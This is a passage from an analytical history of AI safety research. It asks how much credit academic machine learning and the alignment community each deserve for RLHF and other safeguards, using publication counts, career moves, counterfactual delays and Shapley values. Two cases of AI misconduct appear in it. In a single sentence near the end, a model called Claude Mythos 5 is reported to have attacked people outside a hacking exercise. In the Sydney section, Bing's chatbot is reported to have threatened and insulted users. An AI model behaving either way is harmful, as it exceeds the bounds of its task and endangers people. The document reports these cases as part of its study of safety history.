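The genealogy's preprint counts are more informative. They come from a search of titles and abstracts for RLHF, reward models, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and similar terms.

| Year | Preprints on RLHF and related methods |
| --- | --- |
| 2021 | 25 |
| 2022 | 43 |
| 2023 | 275 |
| 2024 | 1,010 |
| 2025 | 1,777 |

That is a 71-fold increase in four years, while the genealogy's count of all AI safety papers grew about 11-fold. Yet the last safety event recorded in the genealogy under "reward modeling" is the 2017 paper. The author attributes this to RLHF succeeding so completely that it became part of ordinary machine learning and researchers stopped thinking of it as a safety topic.

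This is probably right, but the figures exaggerate the growth. The name "RLHF" was new in 2021 and DPO didn't exist until 2023, so the search would miss much of the early work, probably including the 2017 paper. The counts also measure how many papers used the terms, not how the papers described their purpose. Someone would have to read a sample of the 1,777 to estimate how many mention safety.

Labels are unreliable even in the references of a paper plainly about safety. Searching the titles in Bai's reference list for "alignment", "safety" or "oversight" finds only five of the 26, including Facebook's chatbot paper but not the 2017 RLHF paper.

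A researcher who uses DPO to improve a model's mathematical ability has no reason to cite a paper about the risks of advanced AI. If the trend continues, the alignment community's part in developing RLHF will disappear from reference lists, as Akrour's part had by the time Anthropic wrote about Constitutional AI.

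## What careers, co-authorship and funding show

A scientist can learn a method from a colleague without leaving a trace in a reference list. In 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins looked for British laboratories that were building the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced the year before. He found seven by asking each one for the names of others. He found only one of the seven by searching for papers that cited the original publications, partly because the work was recent.

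In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) reported that nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories learned through visits, telephone calls and people who changed jobs. Of the 12 links he traced between laboratories, four involved someone moving for a long period. Even the experts didn't know exactly which details mattered. One laboratory gave up on machining its electrodes because its source had given the impression that the shapes must be very precise, but an American laboratory built a working laser using lengths of aluminium banister rail as electrodes.

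Such know-how is called tacit knowledge. Collins (2001) defined it as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on through personal contact but have not written down or cannot write down. It probably matters less in machine learning, where people can copy code and data exactly. But companies rarely release the code they use to train frontier models, and published settings can mislead, as DPO's learning rate did. Anyone who trains a model on human feedback also has to decide how to instruct the raters and when to stop training.

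A career move is evidence that someone carried know-how to a new employer if that person had already worked on the method and the employer adopted it only after the move. The evidence is stronger if the old and new employers' versions of the method share unpublished details, if the people involved describe the transfer themselves, or if laboratories that had only the papers tried to reproduce the method and failed.

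### The OpenAI team that built RLHF

In 2021, Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. That December, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) reported that models learned much better from ranked preferences than by imitating good answers. Four months later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described a complete RLHF assistant.

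Eight of that paper's 31 authors had also co-written OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3. But the GPT-3 paper was about pretraining, so the overlap mainly shows that Anthropic had people who knew how to build very large models. Only three of the 31 had co-written any of OpenAI's four main papers on preference training from 2017 to 2022. Amodei co-wrote the first three, and Tom Brown co-wrote the first two. Amanda Askell worked on the fourth, InstructGPT, before leaving for Anthropic, as Ouyang and colleagues record in a footnote.

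The two companies' methods are broadly similar but differ in several details. Anthropic skipped the stage in which contractors write example answers for the model to imitate, and retrained its assistant on new feedback about once a week. It used reward models with up to 52 billion parameters, while OpenAI's had no more than 6 billion. The InstructGPT paper came out only a month before Anthropic's, so Anthropic can hardly have built its system from that description. But OpenAI had published its method for summaries in 2020, along with data that Bai and colleagues say they benefited from. Anthropic could have learned RLHF from its staff, from OpenAI's papers or from both, and the author lists can't show which it needed.

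The evidence is better for DeepMind, because Geoffrey Irving has described his own move there. He told Filan (2022), in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, that he, Christiano and Amodei first studied safety methods at OpenAI through thought experiments and toy models. They turned to language models because the methods required people and machines to talk through problems. Irving co-wrote OpenAI's 2019 paper on fine-tuning from preferences, then "carried that forward at DeepMind". In 2022 he was one of three supervisors of Sparrow, a chatbot that Glaese and colleagues trained with RLHF, collecting new ratings of each improved model's responses as OpenAI had done for summaries.

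Irving also said that his team at OpenAI had chosen to work on summaries partly because a rater could judge one by reading the article. He later realised that the best summary often needs outside knowledge, for example to explain jargon or convert a currency. That was one reason for building GopherCite, a DeepMind model that supports its answers with quotations, and Sparrow extended GopherCite's method. His account is evidence that experience on one project influenced the design of another, which overlapping author lists alone cannot show.

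Three DeepMind researchers, including Jan Leike, had co-written the 2017 RLHF paper, so the company did not depend on Irving for the method itself. His move is better evidence of how the work on language reached DeepMind. DeepMind also learned from a competitor's publications. Glaese and colleagues borrowed the goal of a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant from Askell and colleagues, but replaced "honest" with "correct" because their methods didn't address honesty directly.

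The same OpenAI group had links to later work on evaluations. Irving hired Beth Barnes there to run debate experiments with people, before she led ARC Evals. Irving's *Why I joined AISI* describes his move to the UK's AI Safety Institute in April 2024, and Reed has since interviewed him about his new nonprofit, Resolution.

Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's InstructGPT team, joined Anthropic in May 2024. Fortune (2024) quoted his plan to "continue the superalignment mission" there, with a team working on scalable oversight and automated alignment research. John Schulman, another InstructGPT author, joined the same year, according to Fortune (2024). Anthropic had published its RLHF assistant two years earlier, so these moves don't explain how RLHF reached the company. They are better evidence about later research plans.

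### University researchers in the same companies

Other methods reached these companies with people trained at universities. Stanislav Fort, a Stanford doctoral student, had worked on out-of-distribution detection, which recognises inputs unlike a model's training data. He then joined Anthropic and co-wrote the 2022 RLHF paper, in which the team used the technique to reject most harmful and strange requests, with few or no harmful examples. By the timing test, this is as good a case of transfer as the RLHF moves. The technique was less important to the final product, though, because the team treated the experiment as a side analysis.

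Ethan Perez's work spread through both his papers and a change of employer. In 2019, while at New York University, he and his colleagues trained models to find convincing evidence for an answer. Ouyang and colleagues list that paper among the language research that influenced OpenAI's work, although Perez was not on the InstructGPT team. He later led DeepMind's automated red-teaming project, and four of its nine authors, including Irving, also worked on Sparrow. After moving to Anthropic, he worked on the evaluation framework for Constitutional AI, according to Bai and colleagues' contribution statement.

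Researchers can adopt a benchmark without its designer joining their team. Anthropic tested its April 2022 assistant on a short version of the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering before Sam Bowman, who had helped create the benchmark, became one of the company's authors. Another team can use the benchmark without much help because it consists of questions and a scoring rule.

By 2025 the companies' safety organisations included specialities from academia. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, by Arb Research, lists robustness and interpretability teams at OpenAI, and a DeepMind team whose work includes resistance to jailbreaks. Under OpenAI it lists a paper by Aleksander Mądry and two colleagues on how training data influences models of different sizes. Mądry had worked on adversarial images as a professor at MIT. Counting everyone on a company's safety staff as part of the alignment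 community would ignore academic backgrounds like his.

### A census of conference papers

Individual careers are weak evidence about whole communities. A 2026 census, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, covered all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, had accepted since 2019. A language model sorted the papers into four classes by title and abstract: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety. The annual number rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, not counting NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place.

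The team then searched the full text of about 2,300 safety papers for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model checked whether each match was an author's affiliation, an acknowledgement or only a passing mention. About 600 papers had a verified tie. The figures in the middle row below are the totals minus the figures for the other two years.

| Conference year | Safety papers searched | Papers with a verified tie | Share |
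| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 9 | 5 | 56% |
| 2020–2025 | about 1,320 | about 445 | about a third |
| 2026 | 954 | 150 | 16% |

The 2019 sample is too small to mean much, since one paper changes the share by 11 percentage points. The later fall is harder to dismiss because it is based on hundreds of papers. Organisations on the list were involved in more papers than before, but most of the growth in papers came from researchers with no visible tie to them. The team estimates that it missed around 10% of affiliations, so the true shares are somewhat higher.

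A tie doesn't prove membership of the alignment community. The list includes Mila, the Montreal research institute that Yoshua Bengio founded. Mila was the main organisation behind 46 papers, second only to the training programme MATS with 48. The classifier also used a looser standard for crediting non-corporate organisations such as Mila. It credited a company only if the company's authors led the work, so Google DeepMind was credited with 42 papers but appeared on 107.

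The census also leaves out much of academic ML safety. It puts papers on reliability and explainable AI in an excluded class, although its safety class includes 657 papers on interpretability and 298 on adversarial robustness. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which used a broad definition of safety and searched far beyond these conferences, estimated that researchers released about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023. The census has only 215 safety papers from 2019 to 2023. The shares of examined research that counted as safety are much closer, at about 2% for ETO and just under 1% for the census, so most of the gap in the raw counts probably comes from where each team looked.

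Like most academic databases, the census omits forum posts. It also omits preprints, workshop papers and reports that never became main-conference papers. It includes only nine papers on AI control, which aims to keep a model from doing harm even if it tries to. It includes five on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them. Both subjects are prominent in the alignment community.

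Company work is also hard to count. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used titles to classify 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 DeepMind papers. A reader pointed out that the count omitted a separate Anthropic site for alignment research. Another objected that companies publish little of their work on frontier models, so public posts can't show how much of it concerns safety.

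### A different divide: safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller used co-authorship to measure how separate AI safety and AI ethics researchers are. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. If two groups of similar size chose collaborators at random, the figure would be about 50%.

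Roytburg and Miller's safety keywords include "AI robustness" and "interpretability" as well as "existential risk" and "power-seeking", so academic machine learning and the alignment community both fall on the safety side of the divide. A paper by a university robustness group and an alignment nonprofit would normally count as a collaboration within safety. The 83.1% figure therefore doesn't measure how often the two communities work together.

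The study's best-known result also needs careful reading, because a few prolific authors connect most of the network however the groups are drawn. According to the abstract, 5% of papers are responsible for more than 85% of the bridges between safety and ethics. The detailed results give a similar figure for authors, with the best-connected 5% lying on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two groups. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%.

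The number of co-authorship steps between researchers is better evidence of a split. Five or fewer steps connect 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. But ethics researchers are even less connected to one another, at 15.0%, so their field seems to consist of many small groups as well as being separate from safety.

### Whether a grant makes research alignment work

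Open Philanthropy was thanked in 120 of the census's safety papers, while the next most-thanked philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, was thanked in 10. Some of those 120 papers came from university laboratories that study robustness or interpretability. A grant may have helped produce a paper by paying a student who would otherwise have chosen another subject.

A grant doesn't supply the research method. A student who learns to test image classifiers from a professor is using the professor's expertise, whoever pays the stipend. Few people would call a chemistry paper military research because a defence department paid for the laboratory. An acknowledgement also doesn't show how large the grant was, or whether the laboratory would have done the same work with other money. A rule that credits funders, if applied consistently, would give government science agencies part of the credit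 for Anthropic's safeguards, because they helped pay for the training of many researchers it hired.

The timing of a grant can help show whether it started a line of research or supported one already under way. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced $30 million for OpenAI, and the first RLHF paper appeared three months later. The money could have supported later work, but the experiments for that paper had probably begun before it arrived, and OpenAI shared the project with DeepMind. Similarly, Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote *Concrete Problems* before Open Philanthropy funded his students at Berkeley, so that grant expanded an existing interest.

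A university paper is better classified by its content and its authors' backgrounds, with the grant recorded separately. The funder has a stronger claim to credit if it proposed the research question or if the laboratory changed subject after receiving the money. Grant proposals and interviews could show whether either happened, which can't be learned from counting acknowledgements.

Funders also pay for some of the evidence about their own influence. Open Philanthropy funded Arb Research's review, and BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, supported the conference census. The census team has published its data and code, so readers can reclassify the papers and see whether the result changes.

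## What each community's absence would have delayed

Counterfactual delay is how much later a safeguard would have arrived if a given community had never existed. The longer the delay, the more credit the community deserves, just as a funder deserves more credit for a paper that nobody else would have paid for. People often make such estimates informally. A scientist's memoir, *My scientific genealogy and the Toronto ACDC Laboratory, 1988–2022*, suggests that someone else would have found the double helix a year or two after James Watson and Francis Crick, a short delay for one of the most famous discoveries in biology. This is only one scientist's opinion.

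Any estimate of the delay depends on whether a historian imagines removing a paper, a person or the whole community. If the 2017 paper on human preferences had never appeared, Paul Christiano would still have been at OpenAI and could have published the idea later. If Christiano had worked elsewhere, Dario Amodei and Geoffrey Irving would still have been at OpenAI. But if the alignment community had never existed, all three might have spent those years on other problems. Losing a paper or a person can therefore cause only a short delay even where losing the community would cause a long one.

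A historian who imagines a community away must also decide what to keep. Without the alignment community, some of its members would still have gone into machine learning. Without any academic machine learning, there would be no frontier models to safeguard, so it makes more sense to remove only the academic research that the safeguards drew on directly, such as preference learning, robustness, interpretability and benchmarks, and to keep neural networks and transformers.

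### Discoveries made more than once

An outcome is overdetermined when several causes were present and any one of them would have been enough. If two neighbours both report a fire, the fire engine would still have come if only one of them had called, but not if neither had. A discovery is overdetermined if several people were about to make it.

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 inventions that several people made independently at about the same time. They argued that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place. Kelly (2010) quotes one of their examples, the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have invented. Railways and electric motors already existed, so someone was likely to combine them. According to INSEAD Knowledge, critics attacked the list as imprecise about what counts as the same idea. The same problem arises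 with RLHF, where one must decide whether a reward model trained on ratings of news summaries is the same invention as one trained on comparisons of game clips.

Robert Merton went further in 1961. In a passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", and that those made only once need explaining. Merton (1963) qualified this in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*. Lists of multiple discoveries name the people who succeeded, but nobody knows how many others worked on the same problem and failed. If funders supported only one or two groups, a discovery that had looked inevitable might not happen for a long time. Merton also thought that other scientists would eventually make a genius's discoveries, but that it would take a considerable number of less talented people to do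 so. The absence of a whole community could therefore cause a long delay, even if each of its members was replaceable.

Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure how common multiple discovery is, which lists of famous cases can't show. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%. A study of structural biologists, who register their results before publication, found that for 2.9% of proteins, more than one team had independently worked out the structure.

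These rates give a rough estimate of delay. If the chance that someone else publishes an idea in any given year is $p$, the chance that nobody has done so after $n$ years is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 2% to 3%, an abandoned idea has a 54% to 67% chance of still being unpublished after 20 years. If $p$ is 10%, which Clancy suggests is possible for important work, the chance falls to 12%. The calculation assumes a constant $p$, which is unrealistic for AI because the number of researchers and the ability of the models have grown quickly.

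In the structural biologists' records, many more teams also worked on the proteins likely to attract the most citations. Clancy concludes that an idea has backup discoverers when people can see in advance that it will matter. Ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards may go undiscovered for a long time.

The Cold War is the closest thing to an experiment in removing a research community. Clancy describes research by George Borjas and Kirk Doran on American and Soviet mathematicians, who were partly isolated from each other for decades. Americans did much less work than expected in the subfields that Andrei Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold had built up in Moscow. When contact resumed, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague for help with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. Yet the number of papers and citations changed little overall.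 American mathematics had lacked particular results for decades but had kept growing in other areas.

### When a leading scientist dies

There is better evidence on the effect of removing individuals, because scientists sometimes die in mid-career. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined the fields of eminent life scientists who died early. After the deaths, the scientists' collaborators published less in those fields, and other researchers published more. In a working paper covering 452 such scientists, Azoulay and colleagues put the increase at 8.6% on average. The newcomers' papers drew on different earlier research and were especially likely to become highly cited.

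The newcomers did more than finish the dead scientists' projects. They appear to have been reluctant to challenge a living leader, and even after the leader died, they entered only the fields where they met less hostility. A prominent group can therefore delay other people's ideas while it advances its own. If OpenAI had not pursued RLHF, another way of training chatbots might have received more attention.

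This study measures the flow of papers, so it can't show how long any particular discovery would have been delayed. It also concerns individuals in fields with many outsiders ready to move in. It is less clear who would have moved in if a whole community had never existed.

### Christiano and Habryka on RLHF

The best-documented argument about whether a safeguard would have been developed anyway took place on the Alignment Forum in early 2023. Christiano defended his work on RLHF against critics who thought it had made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. His main opponent was Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. They disagreed about whether the work had been harmful, and much of their argument was about whether someone else would have done the same work.

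Christiano wrote that RLHF "was definitely going to be done sooner or later". Doing it early let researchers start on harder problems. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took little interest in what might go wrong with it. Debate and recursive reward modelling also need a model that learns from costly feedback, and nobody could try them until the simple version worked.

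Another commenter objected that Christiano's work had made no difference if other people would have developed RLHF anyway. Christiano replied that doing things sooner is the main effect anyone has in most of science and engineering. On this view, credit depends on how much later RLHF would have arrived without the work and on what people did with the time they gained.

Christiano gave two reasons for expecting a short delay. First, RLHF was becoming more valuable to companies, which would have developed it once it mattered to them. Second, he believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and he thought Schulman would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good, because Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after the success of GPT-3.

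Habryka answered that ChatGPT appeared long after GPT-3, and that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF pipeline in the interim. He left out Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He also rejected Schulman as an example because Schulman was motivated by safety. He thought only a team with no connection to Christiano's circle would count as an independent backup.

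Habryka has the better argument about Schulman if the question is about the community. Schulman co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Christiano, so he could plausibly have replaced Christiano, but not the alignment community. Without that community, he too might have had less reason to work on human feedback.

Habryka's claim about other laboratories also holds up fairly well. He put the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his point. DeepMind had trained Sparrow with RLHF by September 2022, but Irving helped supervise that project after leaving OpenAI. Google's chatbot LaMDA, from early 2022, did not use RLHF. However, academic researchers had already published small working systems for language, so a company that wanted to use RLHF would have had earlier work to build on.

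Habryka's evidence stops in November 2022, which weakens it. Before then, few companies had a chatbot with enough users to make its behaviour a commercial problem. Afterwards, companies all had a reason to develop RLHF, but they also knew that OpenAI had used it, so nobody could discover it independently.

### How much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT

The two men also disagreed about how much RLHF had improved ChatGPT. Habryka called RLHF approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could use, when the public had not yet noticed how good language models had become. He expected that training the model to imitate good dialogues would have worked nearly as well. OpenAI staff later told an interviewer that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year before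 ChatGPT, which supports his view that public access mattered.

For evidence on training, Christiano pointed to two earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the outputs that human reviewers rated highest, and text-davinci-003 with a reward model and reinforcement learning. In comparisons he had seen, the second was only modestly better. OpenAI may have used different data for the two models, which weakens this evidence. Both models also depended on human ratings, so comparing them tests two ways of using human feedback and can't show what a developer would have achieved without any.

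Another participant suggested that the two kinds of training might produce similar good answers but differ more in how well they prevent bad ones. That difference would matter for a safeguard because a company deciding whether to release a chatbot may care more about its worst answers than its average ones.

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT's success led to about $10 billion in extra investment in AI. Christiano thought this far too high until he learned that Habryka put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, which made the increase 2% to 5%. Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release had hastened powerful AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka guessed eight to sixteen. These guesses concern the pace of AI as a whole, so they don't show how much later RLHF would have arrived.

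Christiano also conceded that the early start gained less than he had hoped. Most of the follow-up research did not work well on models of GPT-3's size. He had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results on much smaller models, but was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. Researchers could have spent some of those years on methods that worked better at small scale.

### Sydney as a natural experiment

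Within weeks, Habryka had what looked like a test case. In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine that called itself Sydney and sometimes insulted or threatened users. Habryka believed Microsoft had trained it with the next best method after RLHF, and that the result was not commercially viable. He predicted Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix it.

There is reasonable evidence that Sydney lacked RLHF at launch. A Microsoft manager who described the safety work in detail mentioned fine-tuning, simulated hostile conversations and classifiers, but not RLHF. Sydney also tended to repeat itself, as models without such training often do. TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had advised Microsoft to slow down. But a later New Yorker article, based largely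 on Microsoft's own account, describes hundreds of workers comparing pairs of the model's answers, and calls the method RLHF. The article may be describing work done after the launch, but if it isn't, Sydney can't serve as a test of what happens when a model is released without RLHF.

Even if Sydney had no RLHF, it differed from ChatGPT in other ways:

- Underlying model: ChatGPT used GPT-3.5. Jordi Ribas of Microsoft, whose account appears in the news article *Microsoft*, said that OpenAI had shared a newer model in summer 2022. Microsoft later confirmed that it was a version of GPT-4.
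- Web search: Sydney read live search results, which soon included articles about its own behaviour and text that users had planted.
- Long conversations: a Microsoft manager said that the model lost track of who had said what, and so continued an argument as if it were writing both sides.
- Care in training: LaMDA and text-davinci-002 also lacked reinforcement learning from a reward model, but neither repeated itself as Sydney did, so Microsoft may simply have fine-tuned Sydney badly.

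The press coverage can't explain all of Sydney's behaviour. On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user in India reported on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had replied "you are irrelevant and doomed" (Fortune, 2023). Fortune could not confirm that the replies in the post were authentic, but they resembled those that users saw in February. Microsoft told reporters that it had begun testing Sydney in India in late 2020 with earlier models, so it isn't certain which model produced the replies.

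Microsoft first responded by limiting the length of conversations. By March a manager was describing new versions that used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models", which fits Habryka's prediction. Sydney is therefore modest evidence that RLHF made chatbots easier to control.

It is much weaker evidence of a long delay. A company whose chatbot threatens users in public has a strong reason to find a better training method, and by then several published papers described one. The more RLHF improved a product, the sooner someone would have looked for it after the first embarrassing failure. Habryka's case is strongest for the years before companies had such failures, when the value of RLHF was hard to foresee. The alignment community's absence would probably have caused a real delay in applying RLHF to language models up to 2022, but competition between chatbots would then have shortened the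 rest of the delay.

### Why absences do not divide credit

Even if someone knew how long each community's absence would have delayed the safeguards, those delays couldn't be converted into shares of the credit, because they don't add up to the right total.

In a hypothetical example, academia alone would have produced 4 units of safeguards, the alignment community alone would have produced 1, and together they produced 6. Without academia, 5 units would be missing, and without the alignment community, 2 would be missing. These losses add up to 7, one more than the total, because both include the unit that required the two communities to work together.

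Shapley values, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, avoid this problem. They imagine the groups joining one at a time, record what each adds, and average over every possible order. For two groups $A$ and $B$, where $v$ is the amount produced, the share of $A$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,v(A) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[v(A \text{ and } B) - v(B)\big]$$

If academia joins first, it adds 4 units and the alignment community then adds 2. If the alignment community joins first, it adds 1 unit and academia then adds 5. Averaged over the two orders, academia adds 4.5 units and the alignment community adds 1.5, for a total of 6.

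The difference is larger when either community alone would have produced all 6 units. Removing one would not reduce the total, so anyone who gave a community credit only for what would be lost without it would have to conclude that neither deserved any.

| Case | Academia alone | Alignment alone | Both | Loss without academia | Loss without alignment | Academia's Shapley share | Alignment's Shapley share |
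| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They partly depend on each other | 4 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Either would have been enough | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Shapley shares always add up to the total, but they depend on which groups are counted. In the second case, suppose the companies' product teams could also have produced all 6 units alone. With three groups, each share falls from 3 to 2, although neither research community did anything differently. The method is useful for checking whether an argument about credit is consistent, but it also needs a figure for what each community would have produced alone, and nobody has one.

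The two measures also suit different purposes. A funder deciding whether to support a community needs to know what would be lost without it. A historian of RLHF has more use for a division of credit that counts a community's work even if another community could have done it.

### The other safeguards

Under Clancy's rule, the delay for each remaining safeguard should be short if companies could already see that they needed it, and longer if the need became obvious only later or the method took years of trial and error. Nobody has measured these delays, so the table gives reasons but no dates.

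| Safeguard | Without academic machine learning | Without the alignment community |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written principles and AI feedback | Fairly long: Constitutional AI needed earlier research on preference learning and on getting models to reason in steps | Short for AI feedback, which is much cheaper than human labels; longer for a constitution, which AI feedback can work without |
| Jailbreak defences | Short for classifiers, which content moderators already used; long for sound testing, which image researchers learned from years of broken defences | Short for blocking ordinary abuse, which embarrasses companies; longer for defences against universal jailbreaks that help someone make a weapon |
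| Red-teaming | Short: soldiers and security engineers already had the practice | Short: researchers at Facebook were attacking chatbots to collect training data by 2020 |
| Data filtering | Fairly short: companies that train on web text have to clean it anyway | Short for offensive text; unknown for weapons knowledge, because OpenAI hasn't published why it began filtering for it |
| Interpretability tools | Short for a basic probe, which is an ordinary classifier applied to activations; longer for knowing when probes mislead | Short for probes, which make monitoring much cheaper; long for tools that describe activations in words, which had no obvious commercial use |
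| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Fairly long for good tasks and scoring, although companies also wanted benchmarks for their products | Long for autonomous replication, which no customer was asking about; shorter for hacking and weapons, which other specialists already studied |

The table omits unlearning, which current frontier models aren't known to use.

The estimates for red-teaming are the most secure, since other groups were doing similar work at the time. The long delay for replication tests is also well supported, because in 2022 only people already worried about replication had much reason to test for it. Governments took up dangerous-capability evaluations only after ARC Evals and the companies had begun them, so they don't count as an independent backup. But the delay would have had a limit, because if models had advanced at the same pace, developers would have had a practical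 reason to run such tests by July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack people outside a hacking exercise.

The delays also affect one another. Constitutional AI builds on RLHF, so a delay in RLHF could have delayed Constitutional AI too. Adding up the delays for each safeguard would then count some of the same time twice.

Without the alignment community, the models that need safeguards might also have arrived later. People worried about advanced AI founded Anthropic and helped build OpenAI's language models, and Christiano considered their part in training those models a stronger argument against his circle than RLHF was. Suppose a safeguard had arrived twelve months later and the first model that needed it had arrived four months later. Users would have gone without protection for eight extra months instead of twelve. If the model had been delayed by more than twelve months, the safeguard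 would have been ready sooner relative to the model.

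## The arguments for each overall answer

Most people who argue about the two communities give one of four overall answers rather than estimating delays. They say that academic machine learning contributed most, that the alignment community contributed most, that companies adopted safeguards because their products needed them, or that the question has no single answer.

The most detailed argument between supporters of the two communities is the exchange between Gavin Leech and readers of his 2020 post, *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*. Leech counted anything that helps people control a future AGI as safety work. The exchange took place more than two years before ChatGPT and was not about the safeguards on today's products, so anyone applying its estimates to those safeguards needs to adjust them first.

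### Academia contributed most

Leech was responding to claims that almost nobody worked on AI safety. In 2017 the charity 80,000 Hours had put the number at fewer than 100. He thought such counts missed academics who did relevant work for other reasons. He argued from three premises: academic AI research is enormous compared with EA safety research, some research that makes systems more capable also makes them safer in the short term, and some short-term safety research will also help with AGI.

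He combined the premises in a formula for the share of academic AI research that is relevant to AGI safety:

$$SR = (C \times CS \times SL) + (S \times SL)$$

$C$ is the share of AI research that aims to make systems more capable, and $S$ is the share that aims at short-term safety. $CS$ is a single quantity, the share of capabilities research that also serves short-term safety. $SL$ is the share of short-term safety research that also helps with long-term safety. The first term covers capabilities research that happens to help, and the second covers deliberate safety research.

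Leech told readers to put in their own guesses, and the numbers here are only illustrative. If $C$ is 0.8, $CS$ is 0.05, $S$ is 0.05 and $SL$ is 0.1, the first term is 0.004 and the second is 0.005, so $SR$ is 0.9%. Leech estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. If there were 90,000, an $SR$ of 0.9% would be equivalent to 810 researchers.

He then assumed that a unit of academic work was worth 80% less than a unit of explicit work on AGI, because people who aren't trying to solve a problem are less likely to solve it. He considered this a very high discount. A reader who signed as Vojta was much less certain, writing that not knowing about the risk might reduce the value of someone's work by only 10%, but that 98% wouldn't be too surprising either.

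| Discount on academic work | Equivalent number of AGI safety researchers |
| --- | --- |
| None | 810 |
| 10% | 729 |
| 80% | 162 |
| 98% | 16 |
| 99% | 8 |

For comparison, Leech counted 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, and knew of 37 who worked on safety full-time. A review of research from 2019 included about 110 researchers, most of them in or close to effective altruism. Academia comes out ahead of these groups if its contribution is discounted by 80%, but far behind if the discount is 98%. The result therefore depends heavily on the discount, which nobody has measured. In a later comment, Leech wrote that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound".

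Each premise has a weakness. A head count doesn't measure results, and Leech himself asked for a productivity measure to replace it. One reader objected to the premise about the overlap between capabilities and safety, saying that EA safety research nearly always does more for safety than for capabilities, while most academic research is neutral or does the opposite. The last premise matters most to the calculation because $SL$ multiplies both terms. If short-term and long-term safety are unrelated problems, $SL$ is close to zero, and so is academia's contribution.

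That objection doesn't apply to the safeguards on current models, which are short-term safety by definition. Without $SL$, the relevant share in the illustration rises to 9%, or 8,100 researchers. But that figure includes everyone working on something relevant, and much of their work never reached a product.

The history of particular methods is better evidence for academia. Academic researchers developed preference learning, linear probes and standards for testing defences before companies needed them for chatbots. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* goes further back, to the university researchers who formalised reinforcement learning and backpropagation, a procedure that networks use to learn from their errors. That argument is too broad, because it would also make academia the source of current models' dangers, which depend on the same procedures.

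Transformer also gives a reason to think academia's share has fallen. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 GPUs and hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, which university departments can't afford. Academics can still study smaller models, but they can rarely test whether a safeguard works on the largest ones.

### The alignment community contributed most

Buck Shlegeris gave Leech about a 30% chance of being roughly right about the two groups' relative contributions. He thought it more likely that academic work deserved a bigger discount, because he believed alignment needs focused attention. He guessed that EA safety did about 70% of the value-weighted work. If about 110 EA safety researchers did that much, everyone else did the equivalent of about 47 such researchers' work, which would imply a discount of about 94% for the illustrative 810 academics.

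Shlegeris also pointed out that Leech's own comparison of the groups' work didn't fit his claim about their relative productivity. Leech had listed nine academic contributions from about two decades, including TAMER and adversarial training, but said that two pieces of EA safety research in the 2019 review seemed more significant than any of them. One was Comprehensive AI Services, which describes advanced AI as a collection of specialised services instead of a single agent. The other was about mesa-optimisers, which are trained models that pursue goals of their own. Leech replied that the nine were just examples he had come across, and that there were probably many more.

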